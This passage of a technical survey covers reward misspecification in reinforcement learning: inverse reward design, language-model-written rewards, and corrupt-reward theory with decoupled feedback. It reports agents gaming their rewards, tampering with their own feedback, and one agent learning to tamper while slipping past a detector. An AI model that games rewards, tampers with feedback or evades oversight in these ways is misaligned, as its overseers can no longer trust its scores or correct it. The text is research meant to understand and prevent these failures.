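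A harder version removed the lava indicator. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's reward came from a linear fit to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, worth 0.1, −0.2 and 1. Lava produced numbers unlike any of these, so rewards that fit the familiar terrain equally well gave lava different values, and the cautious robot avoided it nearly as well as before. Literal and cautious robots both did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, which meant that some lava squares were labelled "target" before the robot evaluated them.

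These results are stronger evidence for the inference method than for its use on real robots. The experiments involved no people, and the simulated designer made exactly the kind of mistake assumed in the likelihood.

### When the robot has no feature for lava

The classifier result shows that the robot can be unsure about lava only if it can distinguish lava from everything else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the true reward, or something close to it, must be among the candidates the robot considers. If the robot saw only the red, green and blue values of each square, a weighted sum of the three would probably not express Alice's wishes, and inference could not find a reward that did.

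Someone can supply the missing feature later. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person watches the robot and corrects it in words, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then adds a feature for distance to the laptop, widens it to electronics in general, and removes features that no longer matter. Widening is important. On a scale where 1 is the best possible route and 0 the worst, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature, but 0.59 when the robot had to generalise an existing one. One of the test grids includes lava. But the person gives the correction after seeing what the robot did, which is fine in a simulator but too late to keep a real robot out of the lava.

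In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot that learns from demonstrations looks for gaps in them itself. It faces a form of the lava problem, because if the teacher paid no attention to a feature, every weight on that feature explains the demonstrations equally well. The robot therefore checks how much each feature varied between demonstrations. A cup that stays upright every time suggests that the teacher cared about its angle, while a widely varying distance to the laptop suggests that the teacher wasn't paying attention to that distance. The robot then names the doubtful feature and requests new demonstrations.

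In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the feature raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without naming it lowered the quality by 0.018. The gain is small, and the researchers always gave the robot the right feature to name, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find the gap itself. The method also needs a list of candidate features from the start. A feature that never appears, like lava in Alice's tests, doesn't vary, so this check wouldn't prompt the robot to ask about it.

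### The cost of computing the posterior

To compute $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly, the robot has to work out how it would have behaved in training under every reward Alice might have written, which means solving a separate planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two shortcuts. The first sums over a random sample of possible written rewards. The second uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would drive in training under the written reward, then proceeds as if Alice had demonstrated that driving $\beta$ times. Both shortcuts still require planning, which is manageable on a small grid but not for a robot that needs days of training to learn one policy.

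Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove much of this cost. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return $Q(s,a)$ under the best policy. Getting from a reward to $Q^*$ means solving the task, but the reverse takes one step:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

They therefore train a network to represent a distribution over $Q^*$ and use it to derive a distribution over rewards. On 100 random grids, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of squares, compared with 52% for an earlier fast method. It also learned the video game Pong from raw pixels, scoring 19.7. The strongest competing method scored 20.0 but gave no estimate of uncertainty.

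The method starts from demonstrations, but it should also work for Alice's problem because the second shortcut converts a written reward into demonstrations. The data would still need to include lava, though, because the network learns its uncertainty only from states in its data. Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding states that the expert never visited.

### Avoiding or asking

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that theirs would avoid "a giant pot of gold". In the worked example, four of the five samples favoured the shortcut, but a single value of −10 was enough to make the robot avoid it.

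Bajgar and colleagues measured how much caution lowers the true return in grid worlds. They scale the true return so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best policy 100, and measure caution by the average return over the worst 10% of plausible rewards. With their fast method, planning for that worst 10% lowered the true return from 70.8 to 66.9 and barely changed the caution score, from 49.0 to 49.7. With a slow and nearly exact posterior, it did not lower the true return (75.8 against 75.4) and raised the caution score from 59.9 to 62.1. So a robot can be cautious without losing much true return if its posterior is good. But the truly best policy had a caution score of −4.1 because it freely entered squares that the demonstrations never covered, so a cautious robot would have rejected it.

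Alternatively, Mindermann and colleagues have the designer make a series of choices between rewards instead of writing a single one. To learn how the shopper feels about overnight flights, their program offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Her choice reveals a preference that the original test could not. In simulation, as few as five small questions like this led to better decisions in new situations than plain inverse reward design did. But as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge, questions about a map without lava still can't reveal the lava weight.

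Someone therefore has to include lava in the test environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let the robot propose new test environments before deployment, choosing those where it expects to learn most from the designer's next reward. They tried this with 14 robotics experts who wrote rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. The resulting rewards led to fewer collisions and other violations than rewards tuned on random or visibly difficult scenes. In one scene, the current reward caused a crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) shows how to combine separate rewards, each written for one environment, into a single posterior, so the designer doesn't have to find one reward that suits every scene. The robot can still only propose scenes that its simulator can produce.

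Searching for revealing scenes with the written reward alone would not work. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated mouse to find cheese that is usually in one corner of a maze. An adversary picks the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible return, so if the mouse just learns to run to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese. This method assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual mazes. Under Alice's reward, the route through the lava is the best one, so a robot that takes it has zero shortfall and the adversary would not favor that scene when choosing what to show her.

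Questions also take up people's time, so *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) aims them at what the earlier teaching missed. The robot keeps its beliefs about well-taught features, discards those about poorly taught ones, and asks the person to choose between two movements that differ in the poorly taught features. With few questions, this did up to 30.8% better in simulation than the standard method. To avoid asking about every object on the table, the robot uses a language model to identify irrelevant features and assumes their weights are close to zero. If the model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the robot starts out nearly certain that its weight is zero, the same weight Alice gave lava.

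## Rewards written by language models: simulated humanoids that score without walking

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write rewards by trial and error, so a person no longer has to write each version. The model writes the reward as a short program, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the program based on the results. People still have to decide how to grade the trained robots, and a flaw in the grading carries over into the robots' behaviour.

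*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces the idea behind this method to Singh, Lewis and Barto, who in 2009 distinguished the reward a robot learns from and the *fitness* by which its designer judges the result. The *reward design problem* is to find the reward that produces the fittest policy on average:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the learning procedure, which takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy trained in environment $M$, and $F$ is the fitness of that policy. The formula averages the fitness because two training runs on the same reward can produce different policies.

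A reward doesn't have to describe the goal to do well by this standard. A grasping reward might add up how close the gripper is to an object, whether it touches the object and how high the object is, but the designer judges the reward by how often the trained arm picks the object up. Even a shaped reward with a bad optimum can be the best choice if training ends well before the robot reaches that optimum.

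The designer's intentions then have to be in $F$. But someone has to define $F$ too, so it can differ from the true reward in all the ways an ordinary reward can.

### Searching by hand

The eight driving teams that told Knox and colleagues how they tuned their rewards were typical in using trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward that way.

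Booth and colleagues studied what this does to the rewards in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Its fitness is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

They first trained a standard algorithm on 5,196 such rewards with three discount factors ($\gamma$) and ranked the rewards by fitness for each. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. One reward produced an average of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 well-fed steps over a training run with $\gamma = 0.8$, but only 5,000 to 20,000 with $\gamma = 0.99$. A designer who tunes a reward with one setting may therefore be fitting it to that setting.

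They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour each to produce the best agent they could. In the easiest layout of food and water, 83% of the final rewards had the right optimal policy, compared with 47% in the hardest.

One participant ranked the agent's four possible states and gave each a reward: 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 a step, even though each number looks sensible. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away. An agent that heads for it has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way, and then loses 1 for every step back to the water. Most participants (83%) graded the states one by one like this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

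Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their rewards, meaning that they had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is loose, since it could include a participant who had tuned the reward to a different algorithm. Still, some losses were large. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored about 1,000. Nearly all participants (97%) added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the plain success signal.

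Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. These correspond to $F$ and $R$ in the reward design problem. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) also gives designers a way to measure how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. It warns that this measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

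### One round of an automated search

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark for methods that automate this search. In one run, a robot arm had to press a button in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

The language model received a description of the task and the environment, but not the reward that Meta-World supplies. It wrote eight reward functions in Python, and all eight passed an automatic check for coding errors. The system then trained a separate policy on each reward for a million steps. The best reward produced a policy that pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst produced one that never pressed it. The system kept the best reward, showed the language model how that reward's components for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training, and prompted it to revise the reward.

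Training takes the most compute, so a quick way to reject bad rewards beforehand would be useful. In one series of experiments, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether each new reward scored a scripted expert higher than a policy that moved at random. The test rejected none of the roughly 600 candidates written by language models, so it didn't help identify which were worth training on.

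The button-press run used Eureka, the method that established this approach. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had the language model GPT-4 write 16 rewards per round for five rounds, and repeated the search five times for each task. After each round, the system gave GPT-4 the fitness of the best policy and the value of every reward component at several points in training. The instructions suggested, for example, rescaling, rewriting or dropping a component that had barely changed. Without the component values, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

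Eureka's rewards did at least as well as expert-written ones on 24 of 29 simulated tasks (83%). Eureka had the advantage of being able to try up to 400 rewards per task and select them by the same fitness measure used in the comparison, although the training settings had been chosen to suit the experts' rewards.

The search also found rewards that people might not have thought of. Most correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively but worked much better. In a separate experiment, a simulated five-fingered hand trained on a Eureka reward learned to spin a pen for many turns in a row, which Ma and colleagues report as a first. The hand needed two stages of training, because one that started directly on the spinning patterns couldn't complete a single turn.

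### Feedback from numbers and feedback from video

One of Eureka's tasks was to make a humanoid run as fast as possible. The fitness score was just the distance covered, so a lurching run could score as well as a steady one.

Ma and colleagues therefore tried replacing the numerical feedback with a person's comments on the humanoid's running. They then showed 20 students videos of this humanoid and the one from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the first, which ran a little slower but had the steadier gait the person had asked for. This is evidence that the original fitness measure left out something people cared about. But this method needs a person to watch the robot in every round.

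*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The model first splits a written instruction into subtasks. After each round of training, it looks at recordings of every policy, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise both the reward and the list of subtasks.

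In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Under one version of the reward, the robot leaned on the package with its torso. The package reached the target, so the robot would have passed a success test. The vision-language model scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5, with weak hand contact as the reason. The next version multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so the robot now had to use both hands to earn that reward.

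Lee and colleagues compared their system with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own detailed rewards on four humanoid tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, their system scored 0.70 for how closely it followed instructions, Eureka 0.47 and the benchmarks' rewards 0.25. Their system's success rate was 42% and Eureka's was slightly higher, but Eureka's robots often succeeded in ways that broke the instruction, such as throwing the package to the target.

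The two systems were much closer on 12 shorter tasks with a robot arm. They scored 0.95 and 0.87 for following instructions, and their success rates were 90% and 87%. Feedback on how the robot reached the goal may add little when there are few ways to reach it.

The language model GPT-4.1 gave all the scores for following instructions. A related model, GPT-5, had guided the search, so the result shows that GPT-4.1 gave high scores to behaviour selected using GPT-5's judgements, but doesn't establish that people would agree. The package example is more convincing because anyone can see the difference between pushing and throwing.

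Some systems also have a language model write the success test. *ANYTASK* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates simulated tasks and uses several methods, including a variant of Eureka, to produce training data for real robot arms. The language model writes the test before the reward. Policies trained on this data succeeded in 44% of attempts on a real robot. But the test inspects only the first and last states, so it couldn't distinguish pushing a package from throwing it. In one of the methods, a vision-language model also watches the attempts, and the system compares its judgments with the test results.

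### Which parts of the search help?

Papers in this area use different tasks, language models and amounts of training, which makes their results hard to compare. BIRD implements 14 published methods in a common framework and compares six of them on 21 tasks, with the language model Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Five of the six methods train 40 policies in each search, and the sixth trains four.

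The differences between methods were mostly small, and apart from REvolve, no method was consistently better than another by a clear margin. REvolve, which maintains several groups of rewards and combines the good ones, was the strongest. It led on three of the four sets of tasks and came second to the Reward Design Agent on the fourth, HumanoidBench, where a humanoid has to walk and crawl.

The researchers then switched 30 individual design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped:

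- Give the language model the last four turns of the conversation.
- Summarise the feedback.
- Use task success as the fitness.
- For each reward, test the policy from the point in training where it scored highest on that reward.

Many of the researchers' own ideas didn't help. For example, trying many rewards in early rounds and fewer in later ones made little difference when the total stayed the same.

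The researchers started from the Reward Design Agent and tried 24 combinations of choices on four arm tasks. The resulting method ranked second overall across all 21 tasks, although its search never used the benchmark score. A second version, which used the benchmark's own signal to rank the rewards, came first. Both kept their places when the researchers left out the tasks used for development, so the gain was not just overfitting to those tasks.

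Another measurement suggests that the search makes rewards better for training without bringing them closer to the benchmark's own definition of the task. Each benchmark comes with a reference reward written by its designers. The researchers measured how far the generated rewards were from this reference, using a distance that is 0 when two rewards have the same optimal policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On the Meta-World tasks, the distance was about 0.2 for three of the four methods measured and about 0.3 for the fourth. Over five rounds, it fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The distance was also almost uncorrelated with the policies' scores.

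### Two people watch the robots

To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips of policies from these searches. They used five-point scales to rate completion (whether the robot did the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it moved the way they expected). They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion, on the 24 clips where both rated it, and 0.54 for naturalness, on 17 clips.

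The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores for the same clips, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: robot arm | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo: simple simulated bodies | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax: caring for a person | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
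| HumanoidBench: walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The raters agreed well with the benchmark on the arm tasks, where it is easy to see whether a drawer is open. The two low correlations at the bottom have different explanations. In Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark because the clips often didn't show whether the tool was touching the person. The low correlation there reflects the limits of video as evidence more than problems with the benchmark score.

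The HumanoidBench policies did better on the benchmark than with the raters. The raters gave the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings and marked all 73 as highly confident. The ratings varied so little that this alone could make the correlation low. The highest-scoring policies provide stronger evidence. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but their humanoids flailed their way forwards, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

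The reward for walking multiplies terms for upright posture, speed up to one metre a second and low effort. None of these terms requires the robot to face forwards or take steps. To check that the problem didn't come only from training, the researchers wrote policies by hand that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place. These scored about as high on the reference reward as the trained policies, so the reward itself is flawed, even if one disagrees with the raters' judgments.

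In the Assistax task of scratching an itch, a robot earned at least 75% of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to capture the patient's preferences, so that score indicated a problem that the reference reward did not.

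Two authors are a small and unrepresentative panel, and the study can't establish how common such failures are. Of the 75 clips that the raters considered largely successful, only 11 looked very unnatural. But the study does show that a high score on these benchmarks can go with behaviour that almost nobody would accept.

The researchers also tested Claude Opus 5 as a judge of the finished policies. On low-scoring policies, its completion ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as human ratings were. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for human ratings. Disagreeing with a flawed score isn't always a mistake, since a good judge should mark down a humanoid that scores well by flailing. But the size of the gap suggests that the model has trouble telling a good policy from a very good one.

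The judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result. People noticed the problem, and the researchers rendered the clips again. A search that relied on the judge alone could have kept optimising scores for results that the clips didn't show.

### Does a stronger search make the problem worse?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, then trained neural networks of different sizes on them. With five of the rewards, larger networks scored lower on the true reward than smaller ones. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, so the drop was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

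In one of the traffic cases, the flawed reward measured the average speed of all cars instead of the average journey time. Smaller neural networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others a little. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp. In a made-up example, 19 cars are travelling on the highway at 30 metres a second. If one more car merges and everyone slows to 27, the average speed is 27. If that car is kept at a standstill, the average is 28.5, but the car never finishes its journey.

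The other four flawed rewards caused no such drop as the networks grew. In one version of the Atari game, the flawed reward favored surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. So a stronger learner can do better on both rewards when the skills that raise one also raise the other.

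Pan and colleagues kept the reward fixed and made the learner stronger. An automated search also optimises the choice of reward, and whether this helps depends on how the fitness ranks the resulting policies. Suppose one candidate reward in ten produces a humanoid that flails forwards and scores 0.8, while the other nine produce humanoids that walk and score 0.7. Trying one candidate gives a flailing robot 10% of the time, but keeping the best of eight gives one 57% of the time, and keeping the best of 40 gives one 98.5% of the time. Testing each policy in more episodes would only confirm that 0.8 is higher than 0.7. If the one reward in ten instead produces a good walker and the fitness ranks it first, the same search finds the walker just as reliably.

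*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that stronger language models will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the fitness or the feedback. It didn't test this prediction, because one model wrote all the rewards. Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that including naturalness in the fitness can help. Their fitness includes how the robot does the task, and on two test tasks, raising the number of candidates per round from one to eight raised the instruction-following score from 0.46 to 0.84. That score again came from a language model watching videos. If such judges are least accurate on the best policies, as the BIRD study suggests, their mistakes matter most near the end of a search, when the remaining policies all look good.

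## A household robot with a faulty reward sensor: why corruption cannot be detected in general

The humanoids that got high scores by flailing had a flawed reward formula, but a robot with a good formula can do just as badly if its reward sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The robot gets the most measured reward by standing in the shower all day. Further visits won't correct the mistake, because the fault occurs every time.

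Everitt and colleagues treat sensor faults and badly defined rewards as one problem because the learner receives the same kind of data in both cases. Their example of a badly defined reward is a boat in a racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat circling a lagoon to hit the same three targets, scoring about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

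### The corrupt reward MDP

States, actions and rewards, together with the probability that each action leads from one state to another, make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Everitt and colleagues extend it to a *corrupt reward MDP*, which has a true reward function $R$, giving each state a number from 0 to 1, and a *corruption function* $C$, which turns the true reward into the observed one:

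$$\tilde R(s) = C_s(R(s))$$

The subscript in $C_s$ means each state can have its own distortion. In the kitchen, where the sensor works, $C_s(r) = r$. In the shower, $C_s(r) = 1$ whatever $r$ is. Nothing here is random, so the whole error is bias. The robot always knows which state it is in and what the sensor reads there, but it has no access to $R$ or $C$.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the true reward that the robot misses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. If $G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the expected total true reward of policy $\pi$ over $t$ steps in world $\mu$, then

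$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu,\pi) = \max_{\pi'} G_t(\mu,\pi') - G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

If the kitchen is worth 0.8 a step and the shower 0, a robot that spends 100 steps in the shower has a regret of 80. *Worst-case regret* is the highest regret across all the worlds the robot might be in. This is a harsh standard, since a single bad world determines the result, however unlikely it is.

### Two worlds with the same readings

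The *no-free-lunch theorem* of Everitt and colleagues applies when the robot cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. It states that every policy then has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. The proof pairs each possible world with one in which the true rewards are reversed.

1. Take any world $\mu$ and reverse its true rewards, so that $R^-(s) = 1 - R(s)$. Give the reversed world $\mu^-$ the corruption function $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$.
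2. The sensor readings stay the same, because $C^-_s(R^-(s)) = C_s(1-(1-R(s))) = C_s(R(s))$. Since every combination is possible, $\mu^-$ is also one of the worlds the robot might be in.
3. The robot chooses its actions from what it observes, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. At every step its two true rewards add up to 1, which gives $G_t(\mu,\pi) + G_t(\mu^-,\pi) = t$.
4. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get in $\mu$. The policy that does worst in $\mu$ does best in $\mu^-$, where it gets $t - m$. The robot's regret is therefore $M - G_t(\mu,\pi)$ in the first world and $(t-m) - (t - G_t(\mu,\pi)) = G_t(\mu,\pi) - m$ in the second.
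5. These two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. But $M - m$ is the regret of the worst possible policy in $\mu$. Choosing the world where this gap is largest gives the theorem.

For example, a robot can stand in the shower, where its sensor reads 1, or bake cakes in the kitchen, where it reads 0.8. In one world the kitchen reading is right and the shower is worth 0. In the reversed world the shower really is worth 1, and baking is worth only 0.2. Ignoring the time it takes to walk between them, the regrets over 100 steps are:

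| Policy | Shower worth 0, baking worth 0.8 | Shower worth 1, baking worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always bake | 0 | 80 |
| Always shower | 80 | 0 |
| Half and half | 40 | 40 |

Each row adds up to 80, so the robot can only move regret from one world to the other. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when the total is split evenly, which is where the factor of one half comes from.

The theorem's figure of half is a lower bound, which a robot can't always reach. A robot with ten rooms to choose from spends at most a tenth of its time in the room it visits least. One of the worlds that fit its readings has a true reward of 1 in that room and 0 in all the others, so the robot's worst-case regret is at least 0.9 a step. A robot that ignores its sensor and divides its time equally among the rooms has a worst-case regret no higher than that. This fits Everitt and colleagues' conclusion that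 no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption.

A robot could start by believing that sensors usually work, and in most houses it would be right. But each reading is just as likely in one world as in the other, so experience can't change the odds between them. Likewise, the robot that had only ever seen dirt and grass had no experience that could change its belief about lava.

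### A few corrupt states are enough

Corruption may be manageable if it is rare. Everitt and colleagues next assume that some states are safe, meaning their reward is certainly correct, and that at most $q$ of the remaining $n$ *risky* states are corrupt. They reject the alternative assumption that the error is small everywhere, because the error in the shower is as large as it can be.

They also make the environment easy, since the robot can reach every state from every other and stay in any of them. Good states are common too. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least a fifth have one of at least 0.8, and so on.

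They then compare two idealised agents. The first maximises the observed reward, while the second assigns a probability to every possible world, uses the readings only as evidence, and maximises the expected *true* reward. In the worst case, both have an average regret that approaches $1 - 1/n$ per step, even though the second might be expected to do better because it doesn't pursue high readings for their own sake.

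Five rooms are enough to show why. At most two of them are corrupt.

| Room | Sensor reading | A possible true reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| E (shower) | 1.0 | 0.2 |

After exploring, a robot that trusts its readings settles in room E. In the world shown, it earns 0.2 a step there when it could earn 1 in room A, a regret of 0.8, or $1 - 1/5$. A more suspicious robot might distrust a perfect reading of 1 and settle in room D. But another world that fits the same readings has a true reward of 0.2 in room D and 1 in room A, with everything else correct. Whichever room the robot prefers, that room is the worst in some world. With 100 rooms, the regret is 0.99.

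The proof requires at least two corruptible states and a prior that gives the robot a single favourite state, as all but a negligible set of priors do. It shows that reasoning about corruption doesn't protect a robot in every such world, though a robot that reasons this way may still do well in a typical house.

### Asking about the shower in the kitchen

An ordinary learner receives the shower's reward only while it stands in the shower, so it never gets information that contradicts the faulty reading. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, which lets the robot also learn a state's reward while it is somewhere else. For instance, it could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

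This works if corruption depends on where the robot is when it receives the information, not on which state the information describes. That is plausible for a sensor fault such as water in the electronics, which garbles everything the robot receives in the shower but nothing it receives in the kitchen.

In the simplest example, there are two rooms, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one room is corrupt.

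| Feedback | Received in room 1 | Received in room 2 | Possible true rewards (room 1, room 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Room 1 is 0 | Room 2 is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | Room 1 is 0, room 2 is 1 | Room 1 is 0, room 2 is 1 | (0, 1) |

The robot knows that at most one room is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false, so the robot can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both false. With decoupled feedback, both rooms give the same pair of rewards, and that pair must be correct because otherwise both rooms would be corrupt.

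If the rooms had disagreed, the robot would have known that one was corrupt, but not which. With a third room, it could have settled the question by majority. In general, the robot can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from at least one safe state, or from more than $2q$ states, because at most $q$ of the observations can be wrong and so most are right. If every state meets this condition, the careful agent's average regret falls to zero. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can observe a state's reward only from that state, so the condition fails if any corruption is possible outside the safe states.

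The proof shows that the robot needs only a finite amount of time, but its bound on that time is too large to be practical. It assumes the robot wanders at random until it has received an answer about every state from every state. For a grid of 25 tiles and five possible actions, the bound is about $8 \times 10^{16}$ steps. A robot that planned its exploration would need far fewer.

Everitt and colleagues consider which kinds of teaching could meet the condition. A supervisor can evaluate any situation once the robot is back in the lab, which serves as a safe state, and a story told almost anywhere can describe almost any situation. Learning by watching a person is less reliable, because the person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In one of their examples, a robot in room 2 always perceives the person there as choosing room 2. Either the person prefers room 2, or the person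 prefers room 1 and the robot misperceives the choice. Both explanations predict the same movements between the rooms, and the person's choice has no effect in room 1 that would show which is correct. If the robot considers misperception less likely, it stays in room 2 permanently, even if the person wanted room 1.

Decoupling doesn't repair a misspecified reward. If the designers' formula gives showers too much reward, the robot gets the same wrong answer in every room, so the majority answer is also wrong.

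### Decoupling in a trained agent

Three years later, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind turned the idea into a practical algorithm in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). The agent draws two actions independently from its own policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from the rating.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to wash the dishes or step into the shower. The supervisor's true ratings are 1 for the dishes and −1 for the shower, but stepping into the shower adds 10 to any rating the robot receives. An ordinary learner gets 1 for the dishes and 9 for the shower. With decoupling, the robot is in the shower for half of the questions about each action, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. The dishes then average 6 and the shower 4, which preserves the true gap of 2.

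The guarantee requires the corruption to add the same amount to every rating. The ranking would also survive a fault that replaces every rating in the shower with the same number, because some questions would still get a true answer, but the gap would shrink as the robot spent more time in the shower. A corruption that favours particular answers could reverse the ranking. For example, a robot that had somehow persuaded its supervisor to like showers would get high ratings for showers in every room.

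Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D simulation where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in the room encoded the agent's feedback, and the agent could push the blocks around. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback differed from its true value by more than 10 at any point.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 78% | 1.0 |
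| Standard learner with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling accounts for only part of the drop in tampering from 78% to 6%. The supervisor's approval already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agents that learned from it looked just one step ahead and had no reason to walk across the room to reach the blocks. This shorter horizon alone brought tampering down to 18%. In a second pair of agents, which used Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the true reward, and a person would find it harder to judge the long-term value of every small movement.

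The detector's failure shows that punishing detected corruption can teach an agent to avoid detection. The detector caught every episode with tampering in recordings of a separate agent. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty for detected tampering, it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

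### Picking at random among good options

If no second source of information is available, the robot can still avoid relying entirely on the highest reading. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method called *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random from the top few percent of a trusted distribution, such as the things a person might do, instead of always taking the best option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the guarantee that picking from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, because no option becomes more than ten times as likely as before.

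In the version of Everitt and colleagues, the robot first visits every state. It then picks one at random from all those whose reading is at least some threshold $\delta$, and stays there. Under the same easy conditions as before, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the states pass the threshold. At most $q$ of these are corrupt, and the rest are really worth at least $\delta$. If $|S|$ is the number of states, the expected true reward per step is therefore at least

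$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,|S|}\right)$$

This is highest at $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, where the average regret is at most $1 - (1 - \sqrt{q/|S|})^2$. With two corrupt rooms out of 100, the best threshold is about 0.86 and the regret is at most 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the agents that settle on a favourite. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound falls to about 0.06.

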